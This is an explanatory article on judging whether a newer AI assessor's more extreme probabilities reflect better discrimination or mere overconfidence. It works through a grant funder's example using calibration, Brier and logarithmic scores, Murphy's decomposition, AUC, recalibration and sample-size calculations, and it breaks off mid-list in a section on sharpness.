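# Telling sharper AI judgments from overconfident ones without ground truth

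## What does it mean for an AI assessor's judgments to become sharper?

An assessor is a person or system that reads an item and gives it a number, such as the chance that a research proposal will succeed or that two countries will sign a treaty by 2040. Research funders and forecasting companies have begun to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) as assessors. The models change every few months, and a new version's judgments may be sharper, meaning that its numbers are more extreme than those of the version it replaces. The new version may be better at telling good items from bad ones, or it may only have become overconfident. When the outcomes won't be known for ten years, people who have to act on the numbers cannot simply check which explanation is right.

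### One thousand proposals

Suppose a funder has 1,000 research proposals and an AI that estimates each one's chance of success within ten years. The old version of the AI gives 40% to 500 proposals and 60% to the other 500. A new version gives 10% to 500 and 90% to the other 500, though it may not group the proposals the same way.

The *outcome* is the fact that would settle whether a judgment was right. Here it is whether a project succeeded. Someone has to define success in advance, for instance as a panel finding, ten years from now, that the project reached its stated aim. The *base rate* is the share of all items with a positive outcome. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 projects would succeed if the funder backed them all. The base rate is then 50%.

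*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The old version is calibrated if 200 of the 500 proposals it gives a 40% chance of success succeed, and 300 of the 500 it gives a 60% chance. *Overconfidence* is miscalibration in which the stated probabilities are further from the base rate than the outcomes warrant. If the new version gives 500 proposals a 10% chance and 200 succeed, it is overconfident about them, because it rated them 40 points below the 50% base rate when their actual success rate was only 10 points below.

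*Sharpness* is how far the judgments spread towards the extremes. The standard deviation of the judgments is 10 percentage points for the old version and 40 for the new one, and anyone can compute both figures without knowing the outcomes. *Discrimination* is the ability to give different judgments to items that turn out differently. If the old version is calibrated, it discriminates a little, since 60% of the items in its upper group succeed, compared with 40% in its lower group.

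An assessor can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and the reverse is also possible. If half of all proposals succeed, an assessor that gives every proposal 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. One that gives 51% to every future success and 49% to every future failure discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it is far too underconfident. The literature on LLM judges sometimes conflates the two properties. *PRECISE* (2026), a paper on correcting the bias of LLM evaluations, describes an ideally calibrated judge as one that scores all relevant search results close to 1 and all irrelevant ones close to 0. By the definitions above, that is near-perfect discrimination. No assessor of research proposals could meet that standard, because luck partly determines what happens over ten years, and 60% may be the best estimate that a proposal supports.

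### Three ways to arrive at 10% and 90%

The new version's numbers could come from better discrimination, overconfidence, or both. The table gives one set of outcomes for each case.

| | Successes among the 500 at 10% | Successes among the 500 at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Real gain | 50 | 450 |
| Overconfidence | 200 | 300 |
| Mixture | 150 | 350 |

If the gain is real, the new version has re-sorted the proposals and its numbers match their success rates. If the new version is merely overconfident, it separates the proposals no better than the old version did but gives more extreme numbers. In the mixed case, success rates in the two groups differ by 40 points, compared with 20 under the old version, so the new version is more informative, but it is also overconfident because its numbers imply a gap of 80.

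Every row has the same judgments, 500 at 10% and 500 at 90%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. The rows differ only in how often the proposals in each group succeed, which can't be inferred from the spread. Knowing the base rate helps only partly. With equal groups and a base rate of 50%, the two success rates must add up to 100%, but they could be anything from 0% and 100% to 100% and 0%. An assessor that tossed a coin for each proposal and wrote 10% for tails and 90% for heads would show the same spread, with about 250 successes in each group.

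Simple overconfidence can show up quickly in mathematics, where a proof can arrive within weeks. In the study *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, giving itself at least a 50% chance of solving each. Of these, 92 were still open when the model stated its confidence in each. Leaving out a few badly posed ones, it solved 9, or about one in ten. The error was largely that its estimates were too high overall, which is clear from comparing their average with the share it solved. The funder's problem is harder because both versions of its AI have an average judgment of 50%, which matches the base rate, so checking the average would not reveal a problem.

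*LEAP* (2026), a paper on LLM forecasting, describes something closer to the mixture. It compares a method that spreads probability conservatively over the possible answers with one that concentrates it on a single answer. The concentrated forecasts have a better Brier score (the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, where lower is better) when the favoured answer comes true, but they are sharply overconfident on the remaining questions.

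A funder can lose out by trusting the new version too much or too little. Suppose it rejects proposals rated below 20%, funds those above 80%, and sends the rest to human reviewers. All 1,000 proposals went to reviewers under the old version, but none do under the new one. If the new version is only overconfident, the funder rejects 200 projects that would have succeeded, rather than the 50 implied by the stated probabilities. A warier funder might treat every 90% as a 60% and keep paying for 1,000 reviews. But if the new probabilities were accurate, it could have funded the upper group without review and had 450 successes from 500 grants, which only very good reviewers could match.

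### From scores and preferences to probabilities

Many assessors score a proposal 8 out of 10, or prefer it to another, without giving a probability. An 8 cannot be overconfident, because it doesn't predict a specific outcome by a specific date, so nothing that happens later could contradict it. Classical work on forecasting separates calibration from sharpness, but it begins with a declared outcome, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out. Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test that Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, does declare an outcome. The model receives the context of an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI had already collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so each estimate could be checked against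 a known result.

The spread of raw scores depends partly on the rating scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), LLM judges rated each response ten times. On a scale of 1 to 10, the responses known to be preferred often scored above 8 and the rejected ones only slightly lower, with many ties.

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, found similar bunching when six downloadable models scored 2,267 applications to two British research councils. In one call with 524 applications, the human reviewers' scores, on a scale of 1 to 6, averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82. The best of the models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Thelwall and colleagues note that one can shift and stretch such scores to fit the human scale. Here that means subtracting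 4.70 from each score, multiplying the result by about 2.8 (0.82/0.29), and adding 4.37, so a 5.0 becomes 5.2 and a 4.4 becomes 3.5. This nearly triples the spread but leaves the order of the applications unchanged, along with the model's rank correlation with the reviewers (0.26 on average over four calls).

To turn a score into a probability, one declares an outcome, collects past items that have both a score and a known outcome, and counts. If 200 earlier proposals scored 8 and 120 of them succeeded, an 8 means 60%. When there are too few items at each score, the usual remedy is to fit a curve, such as the logistic function

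p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·s))),

where s is the score and the constants a and b come from the past outcomes. Isotonic regression assumes less, and fits any curve that never falls as the score rises.

The constant b sets the spread. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), 60% is 0.41 and 90% is 2.20, while 40% is −0.41 and 10% is −2.20. Multiplying all the log-odds by about 5.4 therefore turns the old version's 40% and 60% into 10% and 90%. So changing only the conversion, and not the model, can make an assessor look much sharper.

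Where there are no past outcomes, researchers often fit the curve to human scores instead. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses isotonic regression to align LLM scores with human annotations. More elaborate corrections need more anchors, which are items with both the judge's score and a reference score. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that with 100 anchors, a simple linear correction matched a flexible neural one on error per item and gave a better overall distribution, but with 1,500, the neural one did better on every measure. These corrections make the AI's 8 mean what a human's 8 means. If nobody has checked how a human's 8 relates to project success, the corrected score isn't calibrated in the funder's sense either.

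Preferences between pairs need a different conversion. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a strength θ and puts the probability that A beats B at

1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB))).

One then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses. Elo ratings, used in chess, rest on the same formula with different units. But "A beats B" usually means that the judge prefers A, so the result forecasts the judge's verdict and can't yet be used to predict anything about ten years from now.

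Comparisons can be related to success by considering pairs in which one project succeeds and the other fails. If one proposal has a calibrated 60% chance of success, another has 40%, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that only the stronger one succeeds is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that only the weaker one does is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Given that exactly one succeeds, it is the stronger one with probability 0.36/0.52, or 69%. For a calibrated 90% and 10%, the figure is 99%. In both cases, the log-odds of success serve as the strengths. But comparisons determine only the differences between strengths. For example, a pair at 20% and 10% also gives 69%. The general level has to come from another source, normally a base rate.

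The Bradley–Terry model can also hide real inconsistency in a judge's verdicts. It cannot represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares chatbot answers. For one judge, its own ratings on the rubric's five criteria left about 90% of the variation in its overall verdicts unexplained, yet the Bradley–Terry model still produced an almost perfectly stable ranking.

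Asking an LLM directly for the probability that response A is better than response B avoids the fitting, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt for this. In the same paper, recalibrating a judge's scores with a curve that preserves their order improved the level of the scores but not the choice between responses. This is expected because such a curve never reverses the order of two responses.

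### Where outcomes come late or never

An LLM system wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), these reviews gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. This design was cautious, but without scores or recommendations there is nothing to calibrate.

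In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported that CRANE, a network funded by the national funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), had let an AI tool reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any human saw them. After protests, CRANE promised to redo the review (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026). The funder La Caixa also uses LLMs to pick out weak applications, but a human quickly checks each rejection. The European Research Council forbids its reviewers to get any assessment of a proposal's merit from an AI (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026).

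UKRI plans a retrospective trial that will compare an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. The trial can measure agreement with panels, but not whether the panels were right. Thelwall and colleagues doubt that a gold standard for proposals exists. In their data, individual reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.24 with one another. Judging funded projects by their results would be unfair to sound ideas that failed for outside reasons, such as a vaccine with unforeseen side effects, and rejected projects mostly produce no results to judge.

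*TASTE*, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), also uses opinions in place of outcomes. Models choose between two proposals for AI safety research, and a choice counts as correct if experienced researchers preferred the same proposal. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Forecasting looks easier to assess because most questions resolve. On questions that resolve within months, AI systems now roughly equal the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. But long-range questions matter a great deal for decisions, as *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) notes, and nobody can grade the answers for years.

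In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reported that two commercial AI forecasters put the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, while a human expert said 5–10%. One reason the AI gave for its low figure was that the country doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real success might be impossible to verify. Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement was funding. The answers were 1% and 2.2%. He set them aside because he thought such systems probably weren't good at that kind of question. He may well be right, but anyone could use the same argument to reject any extreme forecast they dislike.

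A single surprise is also weak evidence that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so that miss alone could be bad luck. Alexander's stronger evidence is that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, because repeated misses in the same direction are much harder to attribute to luck.

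## How are discrimination and overconfidence separated once outcomes are known?

A few hundred resolved forecasts can show whether an assessor discriminates well, is overconfident, or both, though a single miss proves little. Suppose the funder backed all 1,000 proposals, waited ten years and now knows which projects succeeded. If the assessor had given every proposal either 10% or 90%, the funder could count the successes in each group. But real assessors use dozens of values, and anyone choosing between two versions of an assessor also wants a single figure for how good each one is, which a scoring rule provides. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published an identity that splits this score into a part that depends on discrimination and a part that depends on calibration.

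### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score for a single judgment is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a positive outcome and 0 otherwise. A 90% forecast that a project will succeed scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. An assessor's Brier score is the mean over all items. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for rain forecasts and added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

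The score is *strictly proper*, which means that an assessor gets the best expected score by stating exactly what it believes, and only by doing so. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, prove this in one line. If the true chance is q and the assessor states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared gap is zero only when p = q. An assessor that believes an outcome is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.33 if it reports 90%.

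Some natural-looking measures, such as the plain distance between p and y, lack this property. An assessor that believes an event is 60% likely expects an average distance of 0.48 if it reports 60%, but only 0.40 if it reports 100%. Selecting models on that measure would therefore favor overconfidence. Counting correct calls has a milder defect. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) points out that this measure depends only on which side of 50% the probability falls, so it treats 60% and 90% alike.

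The main alternative to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*, which is −ln of the probability the assessor gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. A 90% forecast of success receives a penalty of 0.105 if the project succeeds and 2.303 if it fails.

### Murphy's decomposition

To derive the decomposition, sort the items into groups by stated probability. For group k, let wₖ be its share of all items, pₖ the probability that the assessor stated, and qₖ the success rate. Let ȳ be the base rate. A fraction qₖ of the group scores (1 − pₖ)² and the rest scores pₖ², so the group's mean score is

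qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ).

This is the identity from the proof above, with an observed success rate in place of a true chance. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ).

The second sum is the variance of outcomes within groups. The total variance of the outcomes, ȳ(1 − ȳ), equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them, so

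Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ) = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)².

Substituting this in gives Murphy's result:

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first term, *reliability*, is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its success rate. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration. The second, *resolution*, measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the base rate. It is subtracted because more resolution improves the score. The third, *uncertainty*, depends only on the questions and peaks at 0.25 when half of the outcomes are positive.

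The resolution term depends on how the assessor sorts items into groups, not on the probabilities it states for them. If an assessor keeps the same groups but changes their stated probabilities from 40% and 60% to 10% and 90%, only the reliability term can change. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) equivalently describes resolution as the variance the judgments would have if each were replaced with its group's success rate.

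Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, calculates the decomposition from the scores of the original judgments, the recalibrated judgments, and a constant forecast at the base rate. The reliability term is the first score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. One can subtract other scores in the same way, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to strictly proper scores in general.

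### The two versions of the funder's AI

The table applies the decomposition to the old version, which is calibrated, and to four possible sets of outcomes for the new one.

| Stated | True success rates | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 60% (old) | 40% / 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10% / 90% | 10% / 90% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
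| 10% / 90% | 25% / 75% | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 10% / 90% | 30% / 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% / 90% | 40% / 60% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

If the true rates are 25% and 75%, the new version is overconfident, with a reliability term of 0.0225, up from zero in the old version. It is still the better assessor, because its resolution rose by 0.0525, more than twice the increase in the reliability term. A reviewer who checked only calibration would wrongly reject it.

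In the mixed case from the earlier table (30% and 70%), resolution is four times the old version's, but the Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.25. An assessor that says 50% every time also scores 0.25, but with zero for both the reliability term and resolution, so you can't tell the two apart from the Brier score alone. Merkle and Hartman (2018) note in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that when two forecasters have equal Brier scores, neither can be better on both calibration and discrimination.

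The reliability and resolution terms both consist of squares, so neither shows direction. A large reliability term may come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a general bias upwards or downwards. High resolution may come from an assessor that gets everything backwards. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns 0 to every positive and 1 to every negative. This classifier has a reliability term of 1 but also the highest possible resolution, because reversing its answers would give a perfect forecaster.

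*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applied the decomposition to real forecasts. Six language models answered 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no access to news or search. Claude Opus's Brier score improved from 0.207 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024, which the models could have encountered in training, to 0.193 on questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards. However, the model discriminated less well on the later questions, with resolution falling from 0.048 to 0.034. The total score improved because the reliability term fell from 0.023 to 0.012 and because the later questions had a more lopsided base rate, which lowered uncertainty from 0.233 to 0.215.

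The terms can also be used to find out why forecasts become less accurate further ahead. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) examined professional forecasts of American inflation and growth. The forecasts were much less accurate one quarter ahead than for the current quarter because they had lost resolution, and Pohle found no sign of miscalibration. So poor long-range accuracy is not, by itself, evidence of overconfidence.

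The decomposition assumes that "positive" means the same thing for every item. For the funder it does, since every item concerns a project's success. In a mixed forecasting tournament, someone could replace "Will the ceasefire hold until June?" with "Will the ceasefire collapse before June?" and subtract the probability from one. The Brier score would stay the same, but the base rate would change, and so would the way the score divides among the terms. Merkle and Hartman therefore average the terms over many ways of choosing which answer to each question counts as positive.

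### When extra spread pays

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, describes a different split that needs no groups. The Brier score is a mean squared difference between two variables, the judgments f and the outcomes d, so

Brier = Var(d) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, d) + (mean of f − mean of d)².

The variance of the judgments, which is their sharpness squared, worsens the Brier score. The covariance between judgments and outcomes, which measures the extent to which high judgments coincide with positive outcomes, improves the score and has twice the weight. If the mean judgment doesn't change, extra spread therefore improves the score only if twice the rise in covariance exceeds the rise in variance.

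The old version's judgments have a variance of 0.01 and a covariance with outcomes of 0.01. The new version's variance is 0.16, a rise of 0.15, so its covariance must rise by more than 0.075 for the score to improve. If the true rates are 25% and 75%, the covariance rises by 0.09, to 0.10, and the score improves. If the new version has only stretched the old judgments away from 50% by a factor of four, the variance grows sixteenfold but the covariance grows only fourfold, to 0.04. That is a rise of 0.03, so the score gets worse. Stretching a calibrated assessor's judgments always has this effect, because the added variance outweighs the added covariance.

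Yates tested the method on 38 volunteers from two universities who forecast 20 college basketball games. The best and worst forecasters both scattered their probabilities widely. The best had a covariance of 0.064 and a Brier score of 0.176, while the worst had a covariance of −0.017 and a score of 0.369. A forecaster near the middle rarely gave extreme probabilities and scored 0.243. Only nine of the 38 did better than 0.2275, the score for always forecasting the home teams' actual win rate.

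Yates also computed the smallest variance that could produce a given covariance, and called the remainder "excess". On average, the volunteers' variance was 10 to 11 times the minimum. A high multiple doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because reaching the minimum takes perfect foresight: the forecaster must give one value to every event that happens and another to every event that doesn't. The funder's old version, which is perfectly calibrated, has 25 times the minimum. A fairer test divides covariance by variance, a ratio that equals 1 for a calibrated forecaster. Yates's averages give about 0.44, so the volunteers were overconfident, though much less so than the comparison with the minimum suggests.

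A newer rearrangement can be misread in a similar way. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) rewrites the score as three terms that are never negative. One is the squared difference between the standard deviations of the judgments and the outcomes, which is zero when the two match. Judgments should vary as much as outcomes only when the assessor can foresee every outcome, so a smaller value is not always an improvement. For the funder's AI, stretching judgments from 40/60 to 10/90 cuts this term from 0.16 to 0.01, but the term for imperfect correlation rises from 0.08 to 0.32, and the total score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33.

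### Where the two scores disagree

Let q be the success rate among proposals at 90%, and 1 − q the rate among those at 10%. The new version's Brier score is then

0.01q + 0.81(1 − q) = 0.81 − 0.8q,

which beats the old version's 0.24 when q is above 71.25%. Its logarithmic score is 2.303 − 2.197q, and the old version's is 0.673, so here the break-even is about 74.2%. If the true rate is 73%, the new version wins on the Brier score, 0.226 to 0.240, and loses on the logarithmic score, 0.699 to 0.673.

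Both calculations are correct. The new version gains resolution but loses some calibration, and the two rules weigh that trade-off differently. Compared with saying 50%, a success forecast at 90% lowers the Brier score by 0.24 and a failure raises it by 0.56, so one failure cancels about 2.3 successes. On the logarithmic score, one failure cancels about 2.7. The difference grows quickly towards the extremes. At 99%, a failure cancels 2.9 successes under the Brier score and 5.7 under the logarithmic score. At 100%, the penalty for a failure is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score. Yates preferred the Brier score because a single wrong forecast made with certainty makes the logarithmic average infinite, however well the forecaster did on the other items.

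The right scoring rule for the funder depends on how it uses the probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues mention that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of elementary ones, each of which can represent a decision-maker who acts when the probability passes a certain cut-off. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally, while the logarithmic score puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%. A funder that rejects below 20% and accepts above 80% has little reason to care whether a 99% forecast should have been 99.9%, but someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe does.

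### What ranking measures miss

Many evaluations of AI report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher judgment than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. For the old version, the success is in the upper group and the failure in the lower one with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They are in the same group, and so tie, with probability 0.48. The AUC is therefore 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60.

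| Stated | True success rates | AUC | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 60% (old) | 40% / 60% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 10% / 90% | 10% / 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 10% / 90% | 25% / 75% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.655 |
| 10% / 90% | 40% / 60% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.984 |

The first and last rows have the same AUC, although one assessor is calibrated and the other is badly overconfident. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that any transformation that never reverses the order of two judgments, such as stretching, leaves the AUC unchanged, apart from the handling of ties. If a new version's AUC rises by more than chance would explain, its discrimination has improved. If the AUC stays flat while the spread grows, the assessor has probably just stretched its numbers. But the AUC alone can't show whether outcomes rated 90%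 likely happen only 60% of the time.

AUC can also make an assessor with poorly calibrated probabilities look ideal. The assessor described earlier, which gives every success 51% and every failure 49%, has the maximum AUC of 1, yet its Brier score is 0.2401, practically the same as the old version's. Anyone with past outcomes could bring that score down to zero by replacing 51% with 100% and 49% with 0%, but no such relabelling would improve the old version.

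### Estimating calibration from limited data

Calibration is usually shown with a *reliability diagram*, which plots each group's success rate against its stated probability. A calibrated assessor's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident assessor's points form a flatter line, above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones. Brier's original paper contained the data for such a diagram. Across 85 forecasts, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

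When nearly every judgment is a different number, analysts group the judgments into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. The choice of bins can matter a great deal. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different pictures with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. Siegert explains that the calculation also replaces each judgment with its bin's average, so the terms add up to the score of a slightly different set of forecasts.

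Another problem is that small groups bias the estimates of resolution and reliability. An assessor that ignores the proposals and assigns ten different probabilities at random, each to 10 of 100 proposals, has a true resolution of zero. With a base rate of 50%, however, chance differences among the ten success rates produce an expected resolution estimate of 0.0225, more than twice the old version's true figure. The estimated reliability term is 0.025 too high on average. The errors cancel in the total, so the Brier score is unaffected, but someone reading the separate terms would credit the assessor with a skill it doesn't have. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the standard method overestimates the reliability term and can overestimate or underestimate resolution. It offers a correction that reduces these biases and proves that no method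 can remove them entirely.

Dimitriadis and colleagues instead derive the bins from the data. Their method, CORP, uses isotonic regression, which sorts the judgments and merges neighbours into one bin when the higher judgment has the lower success rate. Each merged bin gets the average success rate of its judgments, and merging continues until no reversals remain. Suppose four projects rated 20%, 30%, 60% and 80% turn out as failure, success, failure and success. The middle two are in the wrong order, so they merge, and the fitted rates are 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. Subtracting scores as Siegert does then gives a miscalibration term and a discrimination term. An assessor that has everything backwards gets a discrimination term of zero, because CORP merges all its judgments into a single bin.

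The Niamey forecasts include a real example of an overconfident but informative assessor. Rainfall probabilities from a leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the base rate. A simpler forecast based on past climate scored 0.234. Yet the weather model had a higher discrimination term than the climate forecast, 0.044 against 0.032, and its poor score came from a miscalibration term of 0.066. After recalibration, the weather model would have scored 0.200 and the climate forecast 0.212. These figures make both forecasts look better than they are, because there were only 86 days and the recalibration curve was fitted to the same days it was scored on.

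To check whether a departure from the diagonal could be due to chance, one can assume that the stated probabilities are correct, simulate outcomes many times, and redraw the diagram each time. The range of results is a *consistency band*. If the real diagram stays inside it, the data give little evidence of miscalibration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) also shows confidence bands, which surround the fitted curve and show the range of success rates compatible with the data.

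A simpler summary is the *calibration slope*, the slope of the line through the reliability diagram when outcomes are regressed on judgments. It equals Yates's covariance divided by variance. A slope of 1 fits a calibrated assessor, a slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and one above 1 indicates underconfidence. If the true rates are 25% and 75%, the new version's slope is 0.10/0.16 = 0.625. If they are still 40% and 60%, it is 0.25. Analysts often fit the line on the log-odds scale instead, which gives slopes of 0.50 and 0.18. The slope shows the direction of the error and doesn't depend on bins. A single slope can still hide local problems, such as overconfidence about an assessor's favourites combined with underconfidence about the rest.

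### Recalibration

If events that an assessor rated at 90% have happened 75% of the time, its future 90s can be read as 75s. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that this kind of correction can reduce only the reliability term. It cannot recover information that the assessor didn't use. Suppose half of the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and half have a 10% chance. An assessor that says 50% every time has a Brier score 0.16 worse than one that gives each case its actual chance, and changing every 50% to some other number will not improve the score, because both kinds of case would still get the same forecast.

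The funder can compare its two versions by recalibrating both and then scoring them again. If the new version only stretched the old judgments, its score drops from 0.33 to 0.24, the same as the old version's. If the true rates are 25% and 75%, its score drops from 0.21 to 0.1875, and its remaining advantage of 0.0525 comes entirely from better discrimination. Even at true rates of 30% and 70%, where the old version had the better raw Brier score, the new version is better after recalibration, with a score of 0.21.

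The repair requires outcomes, because the funder has to learn how often items rated 90 succeed. It should learn the correction from one set of items and test it on another, since a curve will always look well calibrated on the data used to fit it. Each new version needs its own correction, because reusing the old version's labels would assume the answer to the question the funder wants to settle.

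### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the assessor says p and the true rate is q. The funder wants at most a 5% risk of accusing a calibrated assessor of overconfidence, and an 80% chance of catching an overconfident one. The normal approximation gives the number of independent outcomes needed from the group as

n = [(1.645√(p(1 − p)) + 0.842√(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]².

| Stated | True rate | Outcomes needed |
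|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | about 10 |
| 90% | 75% | about 33 |
| 60% | 50% | about 150 |
| 99% | 97% | about 240 |

The approximation suggests that ten outcomes are enough to show that an assessor's 90% judgments are right only 60% of the time. It is rough for such small samples, and an exact calculation gives 13. Gross overconfidence is easy to detect because failures should be rare when an assessor assigns 90%, yet several soon occur. At 99%, even 240 outcomes would contain only two or three failures if the assessor were right and about seven if the true rate were 97%. Checking an assessor's most extreme judgments therefore takes far more data than checking its moderately confident ones.

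When the new version is both more discriminating and overconfident, the better discrimination takes more outcomes to detect than the overconfidence. If the 90% group succeeds 75% of the time, 33 outcomes will usually show that the new version is overconfident, but showing that the group's success rate is higher than the old version's 60% takes about 61. A funder that stopped after 33 might miss the improvement.

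Overall scores need even larger samples. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over a prediction market with 80% power takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. Comparing two versions on the same questions helps, because a hard question then counts against both. Li and colleagues did this with 1,501 questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1. Even with that many questions, the 95% interval for the difference was 0.001 to 0.017, which barely excludes zero.

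All these figures assume independent outcomes. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features an LLM extracted from market notices improved forecasts for five Australian regions. The final test had 30,720 forecasts at each time horizon, but only five price spikes began during it, on three days. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the Brier score improved by 0.37%, with an interval from −9.74% to 1.39%. Lin and colleagues also decomposed the score, but could not tell whether better calibration or better resolution was responsible. The funder could face the same problem on a smaller scale if 200 of its projects depend on one new laboratory technique, because they may all succeed or fail together.

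## When is a sharper judgment also a more accurate one?

It can take hundreds of outcomes to tell two versions of an assessor apart by their results, but anyone can measure the spread of their judgments immediately, so it would help to know when spread alone is a guide to accuracy. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, still describes this as a central objective of the field. If both versions of the funder's AI are calibrated, the one that gives 10% and 90% is better by this principle. But several different tests are called calibration, and a forecaster can pass some of them even if every one of its forecasts is biased.

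### Four forecasters who pass the same check

Gneiting and colleagues wrote about forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as wind speed. The usual check is to find the percentile at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, half fall below the median, and so on, so a histogram of the percentiles is flat. Statisticians call these percentiles probability integral transform (PIT) values.

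To show what the check misses, Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days. Each day the computer drew a number μ, representing the state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters competed:

- The ideal forecaster knew μ and stated the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster knew only the long-run pattern, and stated a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day.
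- The unfocused forecaster knew μ, but mixed the correct distribution half and half with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random.
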